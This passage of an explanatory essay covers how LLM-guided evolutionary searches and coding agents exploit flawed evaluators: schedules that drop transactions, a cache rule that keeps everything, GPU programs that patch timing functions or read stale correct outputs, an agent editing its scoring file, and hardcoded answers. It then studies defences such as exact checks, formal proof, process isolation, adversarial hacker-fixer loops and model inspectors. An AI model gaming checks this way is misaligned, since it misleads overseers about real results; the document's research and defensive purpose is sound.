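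AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction in each of three workloads and ignored the other 99. It scored 21,277 points, about four times any earlier result. The best program that scheduled every transaction, found by EvoX, scored 4,386.

OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completed the other two workloads. It scored 4,973, only 13% more than EvoX's complete schedule. This smaller exploit is arguably more dangerous, because a 13% gain looks like ordinary progress, so people may not inspect it.

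The exploits also distort comparisons of average scores. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 points over 40 runs, ahead of EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229), but two of those runs found the one-transaction trick. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. Oved and colleagues also list 40 iterations as AdaEvolve's best search length on this task and call further iterations wasted. That probably reflects how early the exploit appeared, since a program that schedules one transaction has almost nothing left to improve.

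They discovered the gap when they ran more seeds than usual and got the implausible score. They kept the exploits in their tables to keep their results comparable with earlier work, which used the same evaluator. Some of those earlier scores may therefore also come from incomplete schedules.

### A compression rule that compresses nothing

When a language model processes a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which entries to keep. The rules were supposed to discard 83% of the cache while losing as little accuracy as possible.

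In one run of 1,500 iterations, a search for rules to compress a model's cache found one at iteration 1,073 that scored 90.7 on a test of long-text tasks. At iteration 1,264, a new rule scored 95.6, the same as the model scores without compression. An edit had removed the step that cuts the list of entries to the permitted size, so the rule kept the whole cache. The evaluator measured the accuracy of the answers but didn't check how much of the cache remained.

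The search's evaluation cascade didn't catch the exploit, which scored 96.1 on the quick test and 95.6 on the larger one because neither test measured the size of the cache.

Poudel and colleagues inspected the code, found the missing step and threw out the result. The score was a strong clue, since a rule that discards most of the cache is unlikely to match the uncompressed model exactly. A rule that actually kept 40% of the cache instead of 17% could have gained a few points without looking suspicious.

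### GPU programs that copy the answer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved programs for Nvidia's GPUs. Sakana said the system made common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster. The evaluator was supposed to check that each program gave the right output and then measure its speed.

Outside readers tested the published programs, and one reported a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let programs avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company apologised and said it would revise its paper.

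Sakana had used tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which describes a later version of the benchmark, lists an exploit that sounds similar. The program computes nothing, but it passes because the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds a trusted program's correct answer, and doesn't check which program produced it.

Other exploits on the list affect the timing. If the evaluator stops its clock before the GPU has finished, even a correct program can look much faster than it is. Some programs contain new GPU code that never runs and get their answers from an existing library instead.

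In some KernelBench tasks, a program could skip the work and still be correct. One such task is to apply softmax to a list of numbers and then average the results. Softmax turns $n$ numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the average is always $1/n$. A program that returns $1/n$ without reading its input is right every time and extremely fast. Someone who only needs the answer might call this a good optimization, but it is an exploit if the aim is to test whether a model can write fast softmax code. METR's quality filters removed 43 KernelBench tasks for this and other faults. Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired most of the faulty tasks but kept some with similar shortcuts because they reflect real use.

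### Conditions checked only at sample points

Georgiev and colleagues saw a related failure in their mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve. Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, for example that a function is never negative. A computer can't evaluate a function at infinitely many points, so the evaluator checked a finite set, and the search sometimes found candidates that met the condition at those points but not everywhere.

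Here is a simple made-up example. Suppose the function has to be non-negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

$$f(x)=-\sin^2(100\pi x)$$

is zero at all 101 points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. Using ten times as many evenly spaced points would catch it, but $-\sin^2(1000\pi x)$ would pass that check.

Checking random points would catch both functions almost immediately, but it could still miss one narrow dip. If the function is negative on only a millionth of the interval, a thousand random points will all miss the dip 99.9% of the time. Such dips are a particular risk when a lower function scores better, because the search can then improve the score by making the function negative at points the evaluator doesn't check.

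The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, and exploits were a frequent problem, although the study doesn't give a count. One candidate defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. Candidates couldn't edit the evaluation function, but this evaluator apparently read the length from the candidate's object without checking that it was an ordinary list.

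The programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, so the participants found exploits mostly by looking at the mathematical objects the programs produced, or at pictures of them. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

### Code that passes every security test

The scheduler's evaluator lacked one simple check that its designers could have written. But for some properties, no practical set of tests is complete. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Harmony Harness*, when they evolved harnesses for coding agents. A harness is everything around the language model, including its instructions, tools and the code that controls it.

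Each task gave the agent a real software project with a piece of code missing. The agent had to write a replacement that worked and didn't contain a known security flaw. The evaluator ran the project's functional tests, then tried an attack that exploits the flaw.

In one version of the search, the model that rewrote the harness could read the evaluator's raw error messages. The search accepted any new harness that passed at least as many functional tests as before. With the final harness, the code worked and the attack failed on all 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% of tasks for the original harness.

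Yu and colleagues then inspected the winning agent's work and found that its code was not secure. They don't say which flaws remained or how many tasks the flaws affected. The agent hadn't tampered with the tests, because each evaluation ran in an isolated environment and the system restored the scoring files after every edit to the harness.

A successful attack proves that a program has a flaw, but a failed attack rules out only that attack. For example, a program might reject the damaged file used in the attack but still read past the end of its memory when it opens a different one. Passing a million tests on randomly chosen inputs would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three inputs in a million trigger a flaw. But attackers don't choose inputs at random, and they may need only one that works.

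Yu and colleagues blame the rule used to accept new harnesses, because it relied on scores from the same 30 tasks that the search was optimizing for. Testing on new tasks would expose a harness that had only fitted those 30. But if each new task also had only one attack, code that blocked that attack without fixing the flaw would still pass.

### How one exploit takes over a population

A search that chooses parents by score will often choose programs that exploit the evaluator. Their children start from the parents' code, so most of them inherit the exploit and score well too. Programs that do the task get fewer children and gradually disappear.

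A small model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each generation replaces the whole population. An exploiting program is $w$ times as likely to become a parent as an honest one, and a fraction $h$ of its children keep the exploit. If exploiting programs make up a share $x$ of one generation, their expected share of the next is

$$x'=\frac{h\,w\,x}{w\,x+1-x}.$$

If one program in a population of 200 is an exploit, with $w=10$ and $h=0.9$, the exploit's share rises from 0.5% to 4% after one generation, 28% after two, 72% after three and 87% after four. It levels off at 89% because one in ten of an exploit's children loses the exploit.

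A rare exploit spreads whenever $hw$ is greater than 1, so with $w=10$ it can spread even if only 15% of its children keep it. Under the exponential selection rule described earlier, $w=e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in score, so $w$ can reach 10 without a huge lead. The exploit in the cache search scored 4.9 points more than the honest rule, which gives a $w$ of about 12 if $T$ is 2 points.

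OpenEvolve sorts programs into cells by length and by how different their code is, and a new program replaces an old one only if it scores higher in the same cell. A program that does the task can therefore survive in a cell that no exploit has reached. But exploits can still spread in other ways. In the cache search, parent selection favoured recent programs as well as high-scoring ones, which made a newly found exploit more likely to be chosen. The model was also given several programs besides the parent, so it could copy an exploit from one of those. The search ran on 12 islands, and programs regularly moved from one to the next, so an exploit found on one island could reach the others.

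In that run, the legitimate rule from iteration 1,073 came from a different line of descent, and the search did not keep it. Poudel and colleagues still had a record of the rule and reported it as the run's result.

Under a keep-if-better rule, one exploit can immediately stop the search from making useful progress. Once an exploit has scored 21,277, a complete schedule would have to finish in less than 46 units of time to become the new best. EvoX's complete schedule took 227. The search would reject a program that cut this to 200 without an exploit, even though that would be a real advance.

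### Why a larger search finds more gaps

A gap affects the results only once some candidate exploits it. If each run has a probability $p$ of finding an exploit, and the runs are independent, all $n$ runs miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction schedule, which suggests a $p$ of about 0.05:

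| Runs | Chance that at least one finds the exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 100 | 99% |

According to Oved and colleagues, researchers usually do one run and sometimes up to three. Someone who ran AdaEvolve three times would have an 86% chance of not seeing this exploit, and might conclude that the evaluator was sound.

The estimate of $p$ is rough because it rests on two successes in 40 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 17%. None of EvoX's 40 runs set a record by dropping transactions, but that doesn't show that EvoX is safer, because its $p$ could still be as high as 7%.

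The same formula works for candidates within a run, if we treat them as independent. If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a certain gap, a search with 1,000 candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a search with a million has a 63% chance. An evaluator that worked well in a small trial can therefore fail in a large search without any change to its code. Real evaluators may also have several gaps. If there are 20 independent gaps and a run has a 1% chance of finding each one, it has an 18% chance of finding at least one.

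In practice, candidates share a lot of code, so a thousand of them may explore less than a thousand unrelated programs would. But selection can lead a search towards an exploit step by step. Dropping one transaction often shortens the schedule a little, so a program that drops one may become a parent, and its children can drop more. For gaps like this, the formula probably understates the risk.

### Accidents and deliberate manipulation

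Evolutionary searches found exploits long before language models wrote the candidate programs. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, a system called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in order, and the repaired program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. The evolved program deleted the file and output nothing, which counted as a match.

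GenProg worked by deleting, copying and moving pieces of code, so it couldn't have intended either result. Random changes and selection were enough.

The cache exploit was probably an accident too. Comments in the code marked the part the model was allowed to edit, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce the limits, and its standard prompt didn't mention them. The model was also running without step-by-step reasoning. Earlier in the same run, another edit had changed off-limits code by cutting a data structure from 22 fields to 5, which suggests careless editing rather than a plan to raise the score.

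Yu and colleagues saw what looks like more deliberate behavior when they removed the protections around their scoring files as a test. The agent went straight to the file that calculated the scores and edited it, and the run's reported score was then 100% on every measure. The redefined list length in the AlphaEvolve study is also hard to explain as a mistake, but code alone doesn't show what a model was trying to do.

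Selection treats these cases alike because a candidate's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score, not on how the exploit arose. Later models can also spread an exploit without recognizing it, since a model asked to improve a high-scoring program has little reason to suspect that the score comes from an exploit.

The difference matters more for predicting the next exploit. If exploits come from careless edits, their past frequency is a reasonable guide to $p$, and fixing a gap removes most of the risk from that kind of mistake. A model that can read the evaluator's code or error messages and work out what the evaluator doesn't check may have a much higher $p$, and may look for another gap after someone fixes the first. Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that after it fixed the known exploits, new ones kept appearing and were often harder to detect.

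## How can an evaluator be made harder to fool?

An evaluator that checks everything the user wants leaves no gap to exploit. Mathematicians can sometimes build one. Most other users have to combine defences that each block only some exploits.

### Check exactly, including between the sample points

Rounding is the easiest gap to close. Agarwal's exact check of the 26-circle packing, for example, leaves no tolerance for a search to use.

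A condition that must hold at infinitely many points is harder to check. The earlier example, $-\sin^2(100\pi x)$, is zero at all 101 sample points and negative everywhere between them. To rule out such functions, the evaluator needs a limit on how fast the function can change. Suppose its slope is never steeper than $L$ and the sample points are $h$ apart. Every point is within $h/2$ of a sample point $x_i$, so

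$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(x_i)-\frac{Lh}{2}.$$

If $f$ is at least $Lh/2$ at every sample point, it can't be negative anywhere. In the example, $L$ is about 314 and $h$ is 0.01, so the function would have to be at least 1.57 at every sample point. It is zero there, so it fails this test.

This check also rejects some valid functions. A function that touches zero at a sample point can never pass, and one that is equally steep but always above 0.01 may need about 15,700 sample points. The limit $L$ has to come from a proof, because an estimate from sample points could miss a steep dip.

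Another solution is to allow only candidates that a finite check covers completely. One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve asks for a non-negative function on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 that makes

$$\frac{\max_t \int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}$$

as small as possible. If $f$ is a staircase with steps of equal width, the integral in the numerator is a graph of straight lines in $t$, so its maximum is at a corner. For two steps with heights 2 and 1, the corners have values 0, 1, 1, 1/4 and 0, and the score is exactly 16/9. No value of $t$ between the corners can change that. The best score before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992, from a staircase with more steps, and the same check works for any number of them.

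### Prove the result for every case

Some results have to hold for infinitely many problem sizes. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The points come from a finite grid whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime $p$. The researchers wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, but the evaluator could test it on only some of them.

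In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a recipe for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then derived a proof and a formula for the size of the set:

$$\frac{p^3}{4}+\frac{7p^2}{8}-\frac18.$$

Georgiev and colleagues compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. For $p=5$, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, which matches a direct count of the points in the published recipe. Such agreement is good evidence, but a faulty proof can still lead to a correct formula. They therefore had AlphaProof, another Google system, rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a compiler checks every step.

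In four dimensions, two of these checks were no longer available. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave only an approximate size, so there was no exact formula to compare with counts. The proof was also too hard for AlphaProof, which needed every step to rely on results already in Lean's mathematics library. The mathematicians had to check this proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

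Later systems can formalize longer arguments. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proofs are about 27,000 lines of Lean. AI had helped find the original arguments. Machine checking is especially useful for such arguments because a language model can write a convincing proof with a subtle mistake.

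A search can also use formal proof to test its candidates. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report that their system proved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. The user supplies a theorem in Lean with the proof missing and marks the parts that the model may edit. When the model finishes, a checker called SafeVerify compares the result with the original theorem and rejects any added axioms. Without this check, the model could prove an easier theorem or assume the answer.

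Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, which is why theorem proving was outside FunSearch's scope. Tsoukalas and colleagues got around this by having a cheaper language model rank unfinished proofs, seven at a time. The search uses these rankings to choose which proofs to work on next, but only Lean and SafeVerify determine whether a proof is finished.

That division matters because the rankings were easy to fool. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the top-ranked attempts on problems the system had failed to solve. Many put the whole difficulty into one unproved step that slightly reworded the theorem. Others relied on "established results" that didn't exist. The ranking model's instructions had warned against unproved steps of this kind. These attempts wasted computing time, but none could count as a proof.

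A simpler agent with no rankings also solved all nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested it only on problems that the full system had already solved, so we don't know how it would have done on the other 344.

### Check that the formal statement is the right one

A proof checker can't check whether the theorem matches what its author meant. In two of the Erdős problems, "density" had more than one possible meaning. The system found proofs for one meaning, which led to a correction of the problems, and then solved the corrected versions. It also solved a problem from the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team found a likely counterexample to the intended version by numerical calculation, and the system proved that it was one.

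For the integer sequences, a language model had translated the conjectures into Lean. The system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms. This check catches many mistakes, but a wrong definition can still pass if it differs only in later terms. For example, if you put $n$ points on a circle and connect every pair, the greatest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 for $n = 1$ to $6$. A translation that used powers of two would pass a test of the first five terms.

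People therefore have to read the statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts read an Erdős problem's statement only after the system had solved it, so the experts had to approve nine statements instead of 353.

Proofs about programs have the same problem. A sorting program can be formally proved to always return an ordered list even if it returns an empty list, as GenProg's repaired program did, because an empty list counts as ordered. The statement being proved also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

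### Keep candidates away from the scoring code

When no proof is available, the user can start by listing every required property and checking each one. The transaction scheduler's evaluator needed to confirm that each of the 100 transactions appeared exactly once, and the cache evaluator needed to measure the size of the cache. Both checks take little compute and are easy to write once someone has thought of them.

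The checks also need protection. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to fake a speedup on KernelBench. The evaluator gets the time from an ordinary Python function, so a candidate program can replace that function with one that always returns zero. The candidate can also find the reference program in memory and make it do extra work, which inflates the speedup because KernelBench divides the reference program's time by the candidate's. This second trick produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

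Both tricks work without editing the evaluator's files, because the candidate runs in the same Python process as the evaluator and can change the evaluator's memory. Running the candidate in a separate process prevents this, as long as the evaluator does its own timing and accepts only plain data such as numbers and text. Accepting only plain data would also have stopped the AlphaEvolve candidate that redefined the length of a list.

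### Vary the hidden inputs

A program can store the answers to test inputs that are known in advance, so the evaluator should choose new ones. The inputs should also vary in kind. By default, KernelBench draws inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so almost every number is between −4 and 4. The version Scaling Intelligence Lab describes can also draw from several other distributions, including some that produce much larger numbers.

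Softmax shows why the choice of test inputs matters. It calculates $e^x$ for each input, which overflows in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic when $x$ is above about 88.7. A safe program first subtracts the largest input from every input. A program that skips this step is slightly faster and will pass every test with normally distributed inputs. But a million inputs from the lognormal distribution, one of the new options, contain about four above 88.7 on average, so a single test of that size will expose the fault about 97% of the time.

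The correct outputs have to vary too. KernelBench accepted errors of up to about 0.01, and in some tasks every correct output was smaller than that, so a program that returned only zeros could pass. Testing on more random inputs wouldn't have caught this. The Scaling Intelligence Lab changed these tasks to produce larger outputs.

### Flag results that are too good to be true

Physical limits can expose an exploit even when nobody knows how it works. A GPU program has to do its arithmetic and move its data, so its running time must be at least

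$$T_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right).$$

Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time an Nvidia H100 needs to multiply two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers by the standard method. This method takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. A reported time below 0.138 milliseconds therefore means that something is wrong or that the program isn't using the standard method.

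The second explanation is plausible, since the search is meant to find new methods. One level of Strassen's algorithm does seven half-size multiplications instead of eight, which would lower the limit to about 0.121 milliseconds if we ignore the extra additions. A time that looks impossible should therefore lead to an inspection rather than an automatic rejection.

A proven limit on the score lets an evaluator reject false results without rejecting valid ones. In the 26-circle problem, Agarwal's proof shows that no packing can have radii that sum to more than 2.71692, so an evaluator can reject any higher score.

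These limits catch only extreme exploits. If a legitimate program takes 0.30 milliseconds and an exploit reports 0.15, the exploit will look like a twofold speedup and pass the check.

### Attack the evaluator before the search does

Zhong and colleagues used language models to find gaps in evaluators in advance. They asked three models to pass the checks for 1,968 tasks without doing the tasks, and the models succeeded on 323, or 16%. Many tasks had several gaps. In one, an agent was supposed to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. It could pass by installing fake packages, by running a fake process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected answer. Fixing one gap would leave the other two open.

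They therefore repeated the process with three roles. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the evaluator to block it, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. If the honest solution fails, the system undoes the change.

Zhong and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that had made the fixes, to use exploits from published reports. The fixes cut its success rate on KernelBench from 62% to zero, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Much of the difference is probably because KernelBench's tasks all use the same evaluator, so one fix protects them all, whereas Terminal-Bench's tasks have many checks of their own.

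Letting the hacker read the evaluator's code helped it find gaps. With access, it twice found the trick of slowing down the reference program, which it never found in 49 attempts without access. Those 49 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 6% per attempt, so a large search could find an exploit that a short trial missed.

Fixes to an evaluator can be too strict. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used a fixed reference solution as the solver instead of a model. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading GPU code, and nobody noticed at first because the reference solution didn't use it. An evolutionary search with that evaluator would have rejected every program that loaded code that way.

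### Have another model inspect the code

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a model-based critique agent in AlphaEvolve's interface. Before a search starts, the agent reads the problem description, starting program and evaluation function, and warns the user about known kinds of exploit. Users can also do a small test run first. Checking at this stage adds little overhead because it happens once per experiment, but exploits were still common in the searches that followed. The study doesn't compare experiments with and without the critique agent, so we can't tell how many exploits it prevented.

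An inspector can also read every candidate's code during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which a second agent does this after each program gets a score and decides whether the program exploits the evaluator. Vesper then excludes suspected exploits from the pool of possible parents.

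They tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem, with two runs per setting. The table shows the average share of programs that the inspector flagged and the best valid score across both runs. "History" means that agents could look up earlier attempts in a database.

| Model | History | Flagged | Best with inspector | Best without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
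| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without an inspector, some of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs scored above $10^{10}$, which is impossible. For the last column, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3. They write that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but their table doesn't support this, because the best score without inspection was equal in one setting and higher in the other. There were only two runs per setting, so the inspector may not have hurt the results either.

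It also didn't replace a better evaluator. Each agent edited code in the same repository as the evaluation code, and an exact check outside the agent's reach would have rejected the impossible scores. Even the score of 2.63599 needs such a check, because it is about 0.000007 above ThetaEvolve's 2.63598308. If Vesper's evaluator allowed overlaps of a millionth, as OpenEvolve's does, those overlaps alone could explain the difference.

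### How reliable are the inspectors?

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested several ways of catching exploits. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. It hid up to ten tests per problem, checked for edits to the test files, and used language models to judge the final code. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no known exploit and raised one false alarm over the submissions from two of the agents. This is encouraging, but there were only 12 confirmed cases of exploits or similar shortcuts, and nobody reviewed all the code that looked legitimate. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which model judges did much worse on larger software projects.

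The hidden tests added little to the visible ones. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were exploits, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other shortcuts passed all the hidden tests, which came from the same incomplete test suites as the visible ones. Hidden tests are still useful as a first filter that takes little compute, because almost none of the clear exploits passed them on the problems with sound tests.

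Checking for edited files caused false alarms too. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct in each of these cases.

Nine other problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote expected answers directly into its code on four of those nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the result makes sense because an exploit may be the only way to get a full score when an honest solution can't pass. An evolutionary search will then select for the exploit. Correcting overly strict tests can therefore also prevent exploits.

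In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the model reviewed its own search, either at random times or after a large jump in its score. In some settings, these reviews lowered the share of KernelBench runs with a public gain but no private gain by about 17 to 19 percentage points. On ALE-Bench, they didn't consistently improve the results and sometimes made them worse. This may be because many KernelBench failures are visible in the code, while many ALE-Bench failures come from overfitting, which can be hard to spot even with a careful reading.

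### False alarms and missed exploits

A judge that rarely raises false alarms can still discard a lot of good work, because most candidates are usually honest. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found that a GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts and missed 16.7% of exploits on longer tasks. If a search produced 1,000 programs, 20 of them exploits, a judge with these error rates would flag about 17 exploits and 45 honest programs, so nearly three in four flagged programs would be honest.

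The discarded programs may include some of the most interesting ones, since an unusual idea can look like a trick. GPT-5's false alarm on the problems with sound tests was a legitimate solution that contained an adjustable parameter. Evolved programs often contain many tuned numbers, so such mistakes could be common in a search. It is safer to set flagged programs aside and have a person review the highest-scoring ones than to delete them.

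Missed exploits can still take over a population. In the earlier model, an exploit was ten times as likely to become a parent and 90% of its children kept it, so while it was rare, its share grew by a factor of about 9 per generation. If a judge independently misses one exploiting child in six, the factor falls to about 1.5, so the exploit still spreads, but more slowly. To stop it, the judge would have to miss fewer than one in nine.

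In practice, the judge's misses are unlikely to be independent. An exploit that gets past the judge once will probably do so again, because the program's children contain nearly the same code. The search removes only the exploits that the judge recognizes, so it builds on the rest. The judge is then part of the evaluator and has specification gaps of its own. For example, a program might contain a comment that leads the judge to accept its code as legitimate.

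Vesper's results may show a mild form of this. The inspector flagged about twice the share of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs when the agents could read about earlier attempts. The agents may have copied ideas from exploits that the inspector had missed, although two runs per setting are too few to be sure.

A person or a different model can inspect a random sample of the programs the evaluator passed to find out what the evaluator is missing. The search shouldn't use these results to choose parents, or it will start to select programs that fool the second inspector too.

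## Is the evaluator the limiting factor, or is something else?

An evolutionary search can be improved through its evaluator, its model, its search method or its problem statement. The evaluator is the limiting factor if improving it alone raises the true quality of the solutions more than similar effort spent on any of the others.

Testing whether the evaluator is the limiting factor requires a fixed measure of true quality, because changing the evaluator also changes the search's own scores. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) uses such a measure for programs that pack items into as few bins as possible. The search scores each program on a small batch of cases, while true quality is the average score over a fixed pool of 200 cases. Before each noisy search began, the experimenters recorded a prediction of how good its programs would be once it had settled. An exploratory search had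 already found a program with a true quality of 0.9559, above every prediction. If the predictions are right, a noisy search that started from this program would still lose it.

### The argument for the evaluator

The case for the evaluator as the limit has four steps:

1. The search chooses programs by their scores, so it can't reliably build on an improvement that the evaluator misses.
2. Language models already write better programs than the ones the searches end up with.
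3. The searches lose those programs mainly because of errors in the scores.
4. A better model or search method would not make up for these errors.

A search depends on both its evaluator's scores and its model. Whether to improve the evaluator or the model depends on how often real improvements appear and how often the evaluator accepts false ones.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of new candidates improve on the current best, by $g$ points on average, and the others are worse by $l$ points on average. The evaluator accepts a fraction $w$ of the real improvements and a fraction $f$ of the others. The expected change in true quality per candidate is then

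$$p\,w\,g-(1-p)\,f\,l.$$

The table assumes $g=1$ and $l=0.5$. The weak evaluator accepts 80% of real improvements and 5% of the other candidates. The better one accepts 0.5% of the others, and the exact one makes no mistakes. The last three columns give points per 100 candidates.

| Evaluator | Real improvements ($p$) | Gains | Losses | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 1% | 0.80 | 2.48 | −1.68 |
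| Weak | 2% | 1.60 | 2.45 | −0.85 |
| Better | 1% | 0.80 | 0.25 | +0.55 |
| Exact | 1% | 1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Exact | 2% | 2.00 | 0 | +2.00 |

With the weak evaluator, a model that finds twice as many improvements only slows the decline, while a better evaluator reverses it. Once the evaluator is exact, it can't be improved further, and progress depends on $p$ and $g$. The case for the evaluator as the limiting factor is therefore strongest when scores are noisy or exploitable, especially late in a search, when real improvements are rare.

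Some experiments support the idea that the evaluator is the limiting factor. When Gideoni and colleagues improved only the evaluation in a search for maths-solving scaffolds, random sampling found a much better scaffold. In Patel and Patel's hotel-ranking search, a larger test set, unlike expert hints, raised the held-out gain, but only to about 0.0006. When the search could also change the model's inputs and combine several models, it gained about 0.01 without a better evaluator.

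### When a correct evaluator gives no guidance

*Don't Gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) reports more than 760 searches on three programming problems, using 12 language-model setups and three search methods. One problem is to find a short sequence of moves that visits every blank cell of a grid and reads the same forwards and backwards. All 286 searches on this problem scored zero.

The evaluator gives zero to any path that breaks a rule, so a program that covers 90% of the cells scores the same as one that covers none. The searches produced over 120,000 programs, and 93% of them used standard methods for exploring a grid. Ellis and Castro conclude that the models were making serious attempts and that the all-or-nothing score was the limiting factor.

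They recommend partial credit but did not test it. Their summary also lists the same zeros as evidence of a threshold in model capability. Both explanations could be right, since partial credit helps only if the models can turn a near miss into a valid path.

A different experiment did vary the feedback. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) concerns programs that approximate derivatives on a grid while preserving certain mathematical properties exactly. The same external checker judged all the programs:

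| Search | Accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Model with feedback on all metrics | 55.0% |
| Model with feedback on structure only | 26.7% |
| Model with no archive of earlier attempts | 16.7% |
| Uniform random search | 13.3% |

Of these three model searches, only the one with full feedback beat random search by a statistically significant margin. The feedback seems to have helped even though the final check was equally strict in every case. But it may not have worked by helping the model repair mistakes, because after a failed proposal the checker accepted refined versions (20 of 42) and fresh attempts (25 of 55) at nearly the same rate.

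### How much does the search method matter?

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method was random sampling, with up to 2,000 programs.

The other, sequential sampling, started with 20 independent programs. It then showed the model three randomly chosen programs that had run successfully, asked for 20 more, and repeated this for ten generations before starting again. It didn't favour programs with high scores until it picked the final winner.

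Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Random sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. These results give little reason to expect much from a more elaborate search on these problems, though with only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, they don't show that sequential sampling is better. They are also evidence against the evaluator being the limiting factor. If choosing parents at random works about as well as choosing them by score, more informative scores during the search probably wouldn't help either method much.

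Ellis and Castro found larger effects from the search method. One of their tasks was to pack polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, into as small a rectangle as possible. With Claude Opus 4.6, EvoX raised the median score by 46 points over a simple greedy search, while AdaEvolve lowered it by 5. GPT-5.4 scored zero in 8 of 11 runs with AdaEvolve but never with EvoX. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, ended with scores near 44 with all three methods.

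The evaluator gave finely graded scores on this problem, so the choice of method can matter even when the scores are informative. But none of the three methods was best for every model, and most combinations had few runs, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Restating the problem

One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, shows how much the formulation can matter. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and the product of these two distances can't be smaller than some constant. Any valid function gives an upper limit on the constant, so the search looks for a function with a small product.

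AlphaEvolve used functions of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2},$$

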